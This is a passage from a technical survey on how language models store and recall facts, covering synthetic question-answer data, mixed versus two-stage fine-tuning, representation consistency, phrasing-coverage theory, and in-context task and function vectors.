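Training on the articles alone worked much better here than two-stage training did for Allen-Zhu and Li. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had already learned to answer questions during pretraining. They also added 64 QA pairs to the articles to keep it from forgetting the format. The smaller model still answered only 30.3% of the questions after the usual QA fine-tuning, although it could predict the articles almost perfectly. The original model scored 72.2% when the relevant article was in the prompt.

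### Synthetic questions and synthetic documents

Putting the source text in the prompt is the usual alternative to storing facts in the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, asked whether training could do better than retrieval. They took 265 long texts, mostly fiction, from the reading-comprehension benchmark QuaLITY and had language models turn them into up to 700 million tokens of training data, roughly 400 times the original length. Some of this data restated the texts as new documents, and the rest was questions with briefly explained answers.

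They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on questions and on documents. When a model of the same size generated the data, the trained model learned more per token from questions than from documents. Using a 70-billion-parameter generator made the documents more useful but hardly improved the questions. Accuracy levelled off in every case, and the best result remained 4.6% (relative) below retrieval.

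With an equal mix of questions and documents, accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%, 2.6% above retrieval in relative terms. This implies that retrieval alone scored about 65%, and the best training on one kind of data about 62%. When Han and colleagues also wrote each document with a particular question in mind, the lead over retrieval grew to 4.4%. Across two models and three benchmarks, the trained models beat retrieval in five of six settings, and combining them with retrieval improved accuracy further.

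Han and colleagues also mixed the QuaLITY documents with questions about medical records. This mix worked better than the documents alone, so practice at answering carries over from one domain to another. Questions about the QuaLITY texts worked best, presumably because those questions also restate facts from the test domain.

These tests are easier than the biography questions because, on QuALITY, the model chooses from a list of answers and writes a short explanation first. A gain there may come partly from better recognition or better use of that explanation.

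### Where the results disagree

Training on questions has not always worked better than training on documents. Han and colleagues note that their finding differs from that of *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), in which a model chooses study strategies for a document and uses them to generate training text. They suspect that models learned less from the questions in that work because the answers had no explanations. In their own experiments, training on answers without explanations also gave poor accuracy.

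*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) compares LoRA modules trained on individual documents. When the prompt contained no source text, modules trained only on questions and answers gave better recall than modules trained on the document text. Including the source text during question-answer training removed much of the benefit, because the model could then read the answer from the prompt without storing it.

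Training in stages can also work. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained models to continue and reconstruct documents, then fine-tuned them on questions, and finally merged the weights with those of the original model to restore its general abilities. This raised accuracy on questions about the documents by an average of 3.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning on questions alone. Extra passes through the questions helped on one document collection but not on the other, so repetition could not reliably replace exposure to the documents. They did not compare their method with mixed training. Their models had also already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment did not test training on statements first and questions only later.

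Gains from a short experiment may shrink in a full training run. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes augmenting encyclopedia articles and other factual sources, partly by turning them into QA pairs. When the developers added this material to a much larger training corpus, longer runs did not bring the expected gains on factual questions and sometimes scored below shorter ones. They then extended augmentation to a broader set of factual web documents. Augmentation and better coverage in collecting and filtering text contributed most to the final model's gains on factual questions.

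### Facts that models encode but don't recall

Outsiders can test the leading commercial models only through their answers. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models this way in February 2026, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collecting eight responses to each prompt. One encoding prompt quotes an article about the Scottish band Love and Money, up to the name of the bassist who helped form it. The recall questions leave out the article. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again.

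GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but still could not recall 26 to 34% without generating intermediate text. Larger models encoded more facts but did not always have fewer recall failures. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share they encoded but could not recall directly rose to as much as 40%.

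Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. For facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% and directly recalled 84.6% of those it encoded. For the least visited fifth, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%.

Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed the order. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions. This isn't certain, because a model could also pick the right option by starting from each option and recalling the fact in its original direction.

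Results did not differ significantly between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording and questions that sounded conversational. This is compatible with the strong effect of wording that Jang and colleagues found, because they fine-tuned small models on narrow sets of statements, while commercial models have been trained on questions in many forms.

Thinking, or writing intermediate text before the answer, reduced recall failures in the strongest models to 11 to 12% of facts. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they had apparently not encoded. Thinking helped more where direct recall was weakest, and it reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. The questions require no chain of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps models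 retrieve stored facts. Some answers may still come from inference or educated guessing.

The gap is real, but the definitions make it look larger. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two prompts, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each prompt and question would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. Real results are not independent, and GPT-5 failed on 17% of its encoded facts even when only the direct questions counted.

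The benchmark also relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions and grade the answers. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with Gemini's grades in 98.2% of cases, and a manual check removed fewer than 2% of the facts. The focus on Wikipedia is a harder limitation to remove. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data, so encoding rates may be much lower for facts from obscure sources.

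The encoding prompt is also disputable because it contains about 100 words of the original passage. These words could help a model guess the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. The words could also trigger a memory that is not linked to the subject, as when a model predicts Anya's employer from the other details in her biography. The model would then count as having encoded the fact, but rewording the question would not help it recall the fact. Thinking might help if it let the model recite the biography first.

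## Why question-answer data helps: shared representations and relation coverage

Mixed training leads to much better recall than two-stage training, even when both models can complete the same biographies. One explanation is that mixed training makes a statement and a question about the same fact produce similar hidden states. Another is that a model can use a question format to recall stored facts once it has practised that format on facts with enough different wordings of the relation. Only the first explanation implies that a model has to see statements and questions at the same time.

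### The same fact from a biography and from a question

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison using pretrained models instead of models trained from scratch. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Qwen-3 (4 billion) on biographies of 10,000 invented people and questions about 5,000 of them. Each biography gives the birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type, always in that order.

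On questions about the other 5,000 people, models given mixed training scored over 38 points higher than models trained in two stages. A failure to store the facts doesn't explain the gap, because the fine-tuned models correctly completed at least 88.7% of the attributes in the biographies and answered at least 98.1% of the training questions. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, at least for Llama, which processed about 321,000 examples in two-stage training and 338,000 in mixed training.

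Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the hidden states from which the models produce an answer. For one person's job, these are the state just before the job in the biography, $h^{\text{bio}}$, and the state at the end of the question "What is the job of Meghan Charles?", $h^{\text{qa}}$. They took both from a late layer (layer 26 in Llama), after the attention update and before the MLP.

Much of a hidden state has nothing to do with the answer, so they compared only the part that a linear probe uses to read it. If the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis for that part, the representation consistency of a fact is the cosine similarity

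$$\text{Cons}_{\text{repr}} = \frac{\langle h^{\text{qa}}U,\; h^{\text{bio}}U\rangle}{\|h^{\text{qa}}U\|\,\|h^{\text{bio}}U\|} .$$

The measure is 1 if the two projected states point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. Whichever way the model was trained, it usually gave wrong answers about people who scored below a certain threshold. For the job attribute in Llama, 76% of the held-out people were above the threshold after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training.

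The threshold is this clean partly because of the method. The procedure that finds $U$ favours directions in which the difference between the two states varies little for correct answers and a lot for wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also rescale the projected states to sharpen the separation. Since the threshold separates right from wrong answers, the 76% and 20% figures largely reflect the same difference in recall.

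Their second measure uses the probe directly. They trained it on questions about the 5,000 training people and then applied it to both kinds of state for everyone else. The inconsistency-induced failure ratio is

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{\text{Acc}(h^{\text{bio}}) - \text{Acc}(h^{\text{qa}})}{\text{Acc}(h^{\text{bio}})} .$$

For example, if the probe reads the right job from 90% of the biography states and 30% of the question states, the ratio is two thirds. In Llama, the ratio was high for every attribute after two-stage training and low after mixed training.

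### Does inconsistency cause the failure?

Zhang and colleagues regard the probe comparison as causal evidence because the same probe reads both states. Using one probe rules out the possibility that the two formats merely need different readouts. But if the probe finds the answer in only one state, the two states must differ in the directions it reads, so some inconsistency follows by definition. An earlier failure to connect the name with the job could cause both the inconsistent states and the wrong answer.

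The choice of layer adds to this problem. The probe can already decode the job at layer 26, so two states may be similar because both contain the same job. In that case, consistency would be a result of successful retrieval, not a condition for it.

A better test would replace the relevant part of the question state with the corresponding part of the biography state and check whether the model then answers correctly. Jang and colleagues restored recall with a similar swap in their experiment on invented capitals. To support the causal claim, the swap would have to happen at a layer where the answer is not yet readable, because otherwise it could copy the answer into the question state.

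"Format" may also be the wrong word for the difference between the two states, because the biography state normally follows several sentences about the person, while the question contains only the name and the relation. In one check, Zhang and colleagues took the biography state from a short statement without those sentences, and the probe recovered the job about as well from the statement as from the question. The earlier sentences therefore seem to matter more than whether the text is a statement or a question.

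Another experiment, which trained classifiers on the final hidden states for different amounts of biography text, supports this reading. After mixed training, classifiers given only "Meghan Charles was involved in work as" reached 81.6% of their accuracy with the full preceding text, compared with 47.8% after two-stage training. Classifiers did much worse when the text stopped before the words for the relation, so the name alone was not enough in either model.

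This looks like the shortcut in Anya Briar Forger's biography: by the time the model reaches the job, it hardly needs the name.

### Gradients and shared weights

To explain why mixed training leads to consistent states, Zhang and colleagues suppose that each loss has its own best hidden state for a fact. Two-stage training moves the model towards one state and then the other. Mixed training minimizes both losses at once, and the model's limited number of parameters favours a single state that works for both.

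They test this with gradient consistency. For each fact, they compute the gradients of the biography loss and the question loss with respect to the hidden state, and take their cosine similarity within $U$. In mixed training, the similarity was about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout for people whose attributes the model recalled correctly. In two-stage training, the gradients diverged while the model learned the biographies. Their similarity jumped when training on questions began but stayed below 0.7.

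All these measurements are for people whose questions were not in the training data, so gradients from their questions never updated the model. If training aligned these people's states, it must have done so through weights that other people's questions changed.

Similar predictions also produce similar gradients. Zhang and colleagues approximate the rest of the network by comparing the hidden state directly with the output embeddings. Under this approximation, the gradient for a fact with answer $a$ is

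$$g = \sum_k p_k u_k - u_a ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $u_k$ is its output embedding. The answer is the same in both formats, so the gradients can differ only through the predicted probabilities. Two similar states will have similar gradients however the model was trained. We would therefore expect the two consistency measures to rise together, and this does not show which one drives the other.

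The experiment on shared parameters is more direct because it changes the model. Zhang and colleagues identified weights with large accumulated gradients from both biographies and questions. They reset these weights to their pretrained values and searched for the remaining weights that best supported recall. In the mixed Llama model, about 470,000 shared weights made up 9.3% of the weights relevant to recall, and removing them lowered accuracy by 58.2%. In the two-stage model, removing 380,000 shared weights lowered accuracy by 27.6%.

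Weights used for both formats therefore matter for recall, but the experiment does not test whether they matter because they make hidden states consistent. The two-stage model also starts with lower recall accuracy, which partly explains its smaller drop. The experiment selected the shared weights using gradients from only 20 people.

### How a question format replaces a relation phrase

In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) prove that two-stage training can work under certain conditions. Each training sentence has a context token, an end marker, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. The sentences all express one relation, which has $P$ equivalent phrasings, such as "was born in" and "hails from". Frequent subjects each appear with $K$ randomly chosen phrasings and rare subjects with one.

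A question consists of the subject and a format token $p$, which is the same in every question and absent from pretraining. After pretraining on the sentences, the model trains on questions about $n$ of the frequent facts. Xu and Chen measure its error on the remaining facts.

During pretraining, the model has to predict "was born in" after "Anya" and "Princeton" after "Anya was born in". Attention learns to ignore the context token and to give similar weight to the subject and the phrase. The MLP has a separate group of neurons for each output token. By the end of pretraining, Anya's name contributes to predicting both the phrases that followed it and the answer "Princeton".

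At first, the format token has almost no effect on the scores. The prompt "Anya, $p$" therefore gives high scores to the phrases as well as to Princeton, and a phrase can score higher than Princeton. Suppose one fine-tuning question is about Ben, whose training sentence also used "was born in". The model makes the same mistake for him, and gradient descent corrects it by reducing the score that $p$ gives to "was born in". This correction also applies to Anya, because $p$ appears in every question.

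The following invented scores show the effect if Anya's sentences used two phrasings and the fine-tuning facts covered only one of them:

| Possible output after "Anya, $p$" | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "was born in" (covered) | 5 | 2 |
| "hails from" (not covered) | 5 | 5 |
| "Princeton" | 4 | 4 |
| Any other city | 0 | 0 |

Princeton now scores higher than "was born in" but still lower than "hails from". It would outscore both if another fact in the fine-tuning data had appeared with "hails from" in pretraining, even if fine-tuning included no question about Anya.

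Xu and Chen describe the format token as a trigger for relation features learned in pretraining. In their proof, the token lowers the scores of the phrases, so the answer that the subject already supports has the highest score.

They also call insufficient coverage a mechanism for hallucination. But in the proof, the output that scores higher than the right answer is a relation phrase, so the model would continue with "hails from" instead of naming a wrong city. This resembles failing to recognize a question more than inventing an answer.

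Fine-tuning also strengthens the link from $p$ to the answers in the fine-tuning set. In the first step, this change is of order $1/n$ for each answer, compared with $1/P$ for each phrase, so it is small when $n$ is much larger than $P$. If fine-tuning continues for too long, the change accumulates and the model may give these answers to questions about other subjects. In the experiments, accuracy on unseen facts could fall again after many steps.

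### How many facts cover the phrasings

Suppose there are 100 phrasings and each fact appears with five of them in pretraining. The probability that a randomly chosen fact did not appear with a given phrasing is 0.95. The probability that none of 20 fine-tuning facts appeared with it is $0.95^{20} = 0.36$, and for 100 facts it is $0.95^{100} = 0.006$.

The model can answer correctly about Anya only if the fine-tuning facts cover all five phrasings used for her. The chance of this is about 11% with 20 facts and 97% with 100. If each fine-tuning fact had only one phrasing, 100 facts would miss a given phrasing with probability 0.37, almost the same as 20 facts with five phrasings each. This is one reason knowledge augmentation can make later question training more effective.

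The theorem of Xu and Chen gives conditions for success and failure, with $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ as unspecified positive constants and $m$ as the number of MLP neurons per output token:

| Fine-tuning | Condition | Error on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | $n \ge C_1 P$ | At most $P\exp\!\big(-nK^2/(2P^2)\big)$ |
| Rank-one updates | $n \ge C_2\, m P^2$ | At most $P\exp\!\big(-nK^2/(2P^2)\big)$ |
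| Either kind | $nK/P \le C_3$ | May stay above a positive constant |

The product $nK$ is the number of phrasings associated with the fine-tuning facts, counting repetitions. If $nK$ is much smaller than $P$, most phrasings remain uncovered.

The upper bound is much weaker than the coverage calculation because its proof requires every phrasing to appear at least half as often as the average, while the calculation only requires each phrasing to appear once. With 100 phrasings and five per fact, the bound falls below 1 only after about 3,700 fine-tuning facts.

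Rank-one updates work because the main part of the gradient is a single outer product, which connects the format token with a vector that lowers the scores of many phrases at once. The theorem's condition is nevertheless much stricter for rank-one updates. With 100 phrasings and 100 neurons per output token, $mP^2$ is a million, while $P$ is 100. Xu and Chen think it is stricter than necessary. In a test with 30 phrasings, rank-one and full fine-tuning were within one percentage point of each other at every data size.

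### Films and capitals

In experiments on artificial sentences, both the simplified model and a 12-layer GPT-2 became more accurate with more phrasings per fact and more fine-tuning facts, and less accurate as the total number of phrasings grew. All three trends agree with the theorem.

Xu and Chen then used PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure entities. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on statements about film directors, with wordings such as "was directed by" and "was helmed by", and fine-tuned it on questions. Accuracy on unseen films again rose with the number of phrasings and fine-tuning questions. But every model made the same number of passes through its data, so facts with more phrasings probably also appeared more often.

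Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B on questions about capitals. Training on places with many Wikipedia page views gave 26.4% exact matches, compared with 20.9% for places with few. This fits the theorem if texts describe popular places in more ways. But popular places also appear more often, so the model may simply store their capitals more strongly.

### Which facts to practise on

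*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) focuses on how strongly a model stores a fact. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences of a subject, a relation and an answer, with some subjects far more common than others. For fine-tuning, they replaced each relation token with a new question token.

The pretrained model could complete all the facts in their original form. Even so, fine-tuning on the most common subjects gave about 10% better accuracy on unseen questions than fine-tuning on the least common ones. The gap grew when subject frequencies were more uneven and shrank with more pretraining.

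The explanation uses a one-layer transformer without an MLP. The salience of a fact is $\varphi(a)^\top W_V\,\varphi(s)$, the score that subject $s$ gives to answer $a$. The model adds this score to the score from the question token, which may favour a common answer, and attention determines the relative weight of the two.

For example, suppose that a question token gives "New York" one vote, and that the right answer is another city, which gets votes only from the subject. These are the resulting scores for a strong and a weak fact:

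| Salience of the right answer | Attention to the subject | Right answer | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

When attention to the subject falls to 0.1, the model gives the generic answer instead of the weak fact, although its weights still store that fact. Ghosal and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on low-salience facts reduces attention to the subject, while fine-tuning on high-salience facts counteracts this effect. Fine-tuning on famous subjects can therefore improve answers about obscure subjects more than fine-tuning on the obscure subjects themselves.

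Tests with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B agreed with this prediction. Training on the better-known half of the facts beat training on the lesser-known half by 7% on MMLU (a collection of multiple-choice exam questions), 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions. It also worked as well as training on the full set. On MMLU, training on only the best-known 30% worked up to 2.5% better than training on the full set.

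*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a related problem called Frequency Shock. Fine-tuned models answered too often with rare entities that appeared in the fine-tuning data, and not often enough with common entities that were missing from it. The overfitting in Xu and Chen's model, where the format token starts to favour answers from the fine-tuning set, could produce the same error. One remedy in the 2023 paper was to continue the pretraining task during fine-tuning, which is close to mixed training.

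Fine-tuning works less well when the model has never stored the facts it is trained on. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), LLaMA-7B scored 33.0% after fine-tuning on facts it appeared to know, lower after fine-tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts, and lower still after fine-tuning on unknown facts alone. Wrong answers did even more damage. Shuffling the answers in ordinary fine-tuning data reduced accuracy from about 29% to 11%, so learning the format of a question is not enough.

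Gekhman and colleagues (2024) also compared known and unknown facts, and found that learning new facts made a model more likely to give wrong answers about facts it already knew. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) applied their protocol to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The advantage of training on known facts grew as fine-tuning continued, but was consistently smaller in instruction-tuned models. Those models have already practised answering questions, so the new data may have less to change.

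### Full coverage, little recall

Zhang et al. and Xu and Chen agree that a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it when asked about it. In both accounts, training on questions about some people changes weights that also process questions about others. These weights might, for instance, help form a task vector, which represents the relation the model should apply.

The accounts differ on whether a model must train on the two kinds of text at the same time. Zhang and colleagues attribute good recall to the joint loss of mixed training, but a joint loss is not necessary, because Allen-Zhu and Li's two-stage models also recalled facts well after training on reworded and shuffled biographies. Xu and Chen's theorem allows for this result.

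But covering the phrasings is not enough either. When Allen-Zhu and Li used one biography per person, they chose from about 50 templates for each attribute and then fine-tuned on questions about 50,000 people. On average, each template was used for 1,000 of these people. With $P = 50$, $K = 1$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the theorem's error bound is $50e^{-10}$, or 0.2%, but the model got about 90% of the test questions wrong.

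This does not contradict the theorem, because the biographies do not meet its assumptions. In Xu and Chen's sentences, the subject is next to the relation phrase and no other fact about the subject comes before the answer, so their model cannot learn to predict Anya's employer from her birth date. For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain why shuffling the sentences helped Allen-Zhu and Li more than rewording them.

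Zhang and colleagues include this shortcut in their experiments, and their most informative evidence is the comparison of short and full biography texts. But they study clean, invented facts that small models learned during fine-tuning, and they assume a linear map can extract the answer. They also give no rule for how many questions mixed training needs.

The theorem's other assumptions make storing facts much easier, because they ensure that stored facts hardly interfere with each other. The embeddings are assumed to be orthogonal, with dimension at least of order $mN(N+P)^2/\lambda^2$, where $N$ is the number of facts, $P$ is the number of phrasings and $\lambda$ scales the output. For 1,000 facts and 100 phrasings, with $m = 100$ and $\lambda = 200$ as in the simulations, this is about three million dimensions.

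Having only one relation also makes the question easier. If the data included employers, Anya's name would support both "Princeton" and "Meta Platforms", and suppressing the relation phrases would not determine which one the model gives. Xu and Chen write that their analysis extends readily to several relations. In the mechanism they prove, however, the format token would also have to favour the right kind of answer. The model would therefore need some version of the link from the format token to particular answers that contributes to overfitting when there is only one relation.

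Ghosal and colleagues' theory suggests another reason why two-stage training fails on single biographies. If the model predicts Anya's employer from her birth date and city, it associates her name only weakly with the employer, so the fact has low salience even though the model can recite it. Questions about thousands of such people would then train the model on low-salience facts, and could teach it to rely on the question and guess a common answer. One could test this by measuring attention to the name before and after question training. Attention should fall in models trained on single biographies and fall less in models trained on reworded and shuffled ones.

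## Recall when the examples in a prompt show the relation

A capable language model continues the prompt "Japan Tokyo France Paris China" with "Beijing". *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce in-context factual recall. The two pairs in the prompt show the relation between country and capital without stating it, and the model has to recall "Beijing" from its parameters because the prompt doesn't contain it. The task is a special case of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

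Even recognizing the relation takes stored knowledge, because a model can tell how Japan and Tokyo are related only if it already links the two. The pairs may also fit more than one relation. Tokyo and Paris are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries, so the answer for China could be Beijing or Shanghai.

### Moving a relation from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses the examples into a single vector. For capitals, the test works as follows:

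1. Run the model on several pairs such as "France → Paris", followed by an unrelated query and an arrow.
2. Save the hidden state at the last arrow in a middle layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "China →" without any examples, and replace the arrow's hidden state in the same layer with the saved vector.

The first run contains no information about China, and the second does not include the examples, so if the model still answers "Beijing", the relation must have come from the vector.

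Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a task vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%. On capitals, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 86% with examples, 84% with the vector and 17% with neither.

Hendel and colleagues also scored the task vectors against the vocabulary. For capitals in this LLaMA model, the top tokens included "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London". So the vector seems to promote possible answers as well as identify the relation, much like a relation's list of answers in vote counting.

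In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the relation. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a relation, and restored one head's normal output at a time. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads that did most to bring back the right answer. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The researchers call the sum of the heads' average outputs a function vector.

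Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer when it saw ten examples. The effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers. They conclude that the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers rather than simply shifting the output towards the answer.

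*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism that forms task vectors as poorly understood and conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

### From Poland to Warsaw by addition

For some relations, adding a vector to the hidden state may be enough to recall the answer. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave a 24-layer GPT-2 model one question about a capital with its answer, then asked for the capital of Poland. After every layer, they used the hidden state at the last position to score the possible next tokens. "Poland" was the top token for several layers, until the MLP in layer 19 added a vector and "Warsaw" became the top token.

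The same vector worked for other countries. Inserting it into a nonsense prompt that repeated "table mug free China" made "Beijing" the model's top prediction. The arithmetic resembles that of Word2Vec, an earlier method that gives each word one fixed vector. In Word2Vec, Paris − France + Poland lies close to Warsaw.

A vector that is the same for every country can only move the hidden state towards capitals in general, and cannot contain the fact that Beijing is China's capital. So the hidden state for "China" must already be closer to Beijing than to other capitals in some respect, as geometric storage predicts for the later layers.

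The vector had a modest effect. Across the world's capitals, it improved the average rank of the right answer from about tenth to third. The right answer became the top token in 21.3% of cases, and the vector had no real effect in about 37%. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J.

Addition also seems to be limited to certain relations. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of it for a person's nationality, a country's official language or an animal's category, where several subjects share an answer. The subject never became the model's top prediction before the answer did. The model still gave the right nationality 73% of the time and the right language 71%, so it must use another method. Noun plurals mostly lacked the pattern too, although each noun has its own plural.

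The algebra shows a further limit. If the network adds a relation vector $a$ to a subject vector $x$ just before the output, the score of answer $y$ is

$$u_y^\top (x + a) = u_y^\top x + u_y^\top a .$$

One term depends only on the subject and the other only on the relation, so this is another case of vote counting. It fails on Anya's and Ben's birth and work cities for the same reason as before. Adding the vector at an earlier layer, as in the experiments on function vectors, avoids this limit if later MLPs look up the subject and relation as a pair.

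### Beijing as a + b

Bu and colleagues start from the cases in which addition works and ask how training could produce it. They give each relation a direction $a$ and each item a direction $b$ or $-b$, which is orthogonal to $a$. All these directions have length 1, and those of different relations are orthogonal to each other. For capitals, let $b$ stand for China and $-b$ for Japan:

| Word | Vector |
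|---|---|
| China | $0.1a + b$ |
| Beijing | $a + b$ |
| Japan | $0.1a - b$ |
| Tokyo | $a - b$ |

The answers contain much more of the relation's direction than the subjects do. Bu and colleagues base this on GPT-2's hidden states, where answers align with the task vector more closely than subjects do.

If the model adds the task vector $a$ to China's vector, the sum is $1.1a + b$. Its dot product with Beijing's vector is $1.1 + 1 = 2.1$, and with Tokyo's it is $1.1 - 1 = 0.1$. The only China-specific information the model needs is the $b$ already in China's vector.

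A word can take part in several relations, and its vector is the sum of one term for each. The vector for "China", for example, has one term for its national symbol, the panda, and another for its national flower, the peony. The examples in a prompt show which relation is meant because they all share that relation's direction, while their other terms vary.

The network has one attention layer. With $\bar z$ for the attention-weighted average of all tokens before the query and $z_L$ for the query itself, its output is

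$$h = \frac{W_V\,\bar z}{\|W_V\,\bar z\|} + z_L .$$

The first term should be the task vector. The residual connection supplies the second term, so the subject reaches the output unchanged. Bu and colleagues call $W_V$ the MLP, but it is a single matrix without a nonlinear function of its own.

### Single sentences and lists of pairs

The theorem compares different kinds of training text. A "QA sentence" contains one subject, its answer, some common words and a token for the relation, whose vector is $a$. A word-label prompt, such as the one about China, is a list of bare pairs followed by a query.

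After training on QA sentences, the network's first term points almost entirely along the right $a$. This holds even when the test prompts are lists of bare pairs, a format that did not appear in its training data. The network's error rate on these lists can be made as small as desired with enough examples in the prompt and low enough noise.

After training on word-label prompts, the first term is a mixture of $a$ and item directions such as $b$. The error rate then stays above a positive constant, even though the training and test prompts have the same form.

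The gradient shows where the item directions come from. One step of gradient descent changes $W_V$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Pi\big(u_y - \sum_k p_k u_k\big)\,\bar z^\top}{\|W_V\,\bar z\|}\right],$$

where $u_y$ is the right answer, $p_k$ is the model's probability for token $k$, and $\Pi$ removes the part parallel to $W_V \bar z$, because the normalization ignores changes in length. Like the gradient of a simple associative memory, this is a sum of outer products. The key is $\bar z$, so the matrix learns to respond only to directions that occur in the tokens before the query.

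In "the capital of China", the words before "China" contain $a$ but no $b$. The matrix therefore learns to pass on $a$, while its response to $b$ stays close to its random starting value. In a list of pairs, the words before the query include other countries and capitals, so $\bar z$ also contains item directions. The matrix learns to pass on some of these, so the vector that should represent only the relation also contains traces of Japan and France.

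With word-label prompts, longer training does not shrink the response to some item directions relative to the response to $a$, because both grow at the same rate. The response to $a$ first grows linearly with the number of steps. Later, the denominator $\|W_V \bar z\|$ grows too and slows this to roughly the square root of the number of steps.

For example, suppose that the traces turn the task vector from $a$ into $(a-b)/\sqrt 2$. With all vocabulary vectors scaled to the same length, the scores for a query about China are:

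| Candidate | Task vector $a$ | Task vector $(a-b)/\sqrt 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, $a+b$ | 1.48 | 0.78 |
| Tokyo, $a-b$ | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| China, $0.1a+b$ | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| capital, $a$ | 1.10 | 0.81 |

The $-b$ in the mixed vector cancels most of China's own $b$. What remains is mainly the relation, and the network answers "capital".

Bu and colleagues attribute the unwanted growth to uneven co-occurrence between items in the examples and items in the queries. If the items are drawn independently, the imbalance should shrink as the training set grows, so the failure of word-label training may depend partly on limited data. This is worth testing with much larger training sets.

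### New items and mixed relations

The theory predicts that a network trained on QA sentences can handle several kinds of new input:

- It can compute a task vector from example pairs alone, and the vector then works for any query about the same relation.
- It can answer queries about items whose directions were absent from training.
- It can use new relation directions, provided that they are sums of learned ones with non-negative weights.
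- If a prompt mixes up to three relations, it forms a weighted average of their vectors.

The result for new items is modest. The residual connection carries any $b$ to the output, and the theory assumes that the new subject and its answer already share that $b$, so the network only applies a known relation to a pair whose vectors already match rather than learning a new fact.

In the simulations, QA training brought the test error to zero within 2,000 passes through the data, while the error with word-label prompts was still about 0.2 after 5,000 passes. These runs used two relations in 3,000 dimensions and at most a few hundred training examples. With only two items per relation, the basic vocabulary contains four subject-answer pairs, so the simulations test training dynamics, not the network's capacity.

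Bu and colleagues limit their claims to some factual tasks with single-token words. They also note that in GPT-2, the vector that turns Poland into Warsaw does not exactly match the model's representation of "capital", although their theory treats the two as the same.

### A statement would do as well

The theorem is meant to explain why question-answer data improves recall, an effect found by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Zhang and colleagues. However, a footnote in the paper allows the "QA sentence" to be a factual statement, such as "The capital of China" followed by "Beijing". The proof doesn't distinguish statements from questions, so it can't explain why a model that has read a fact as a statement recalls it better after training on questions.

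In this theory, a token that names the relation helps, but it is not enough by itself. Bu and colleagues also trained networks on lists in which every example was a complete QA sentence that named the relation, and these networks failed in the same way as those trained on bare pairs. In the training text, the words before the query must also be free of other subjects and answers.

The theory also leaves out the failure that Allen-Zhu and Li observed, in which the model had not linked Anya's employer to her name. In the theory, China and Beijing are linked from the start because both vectors contain $b$, so the model only has to find the relation during training.

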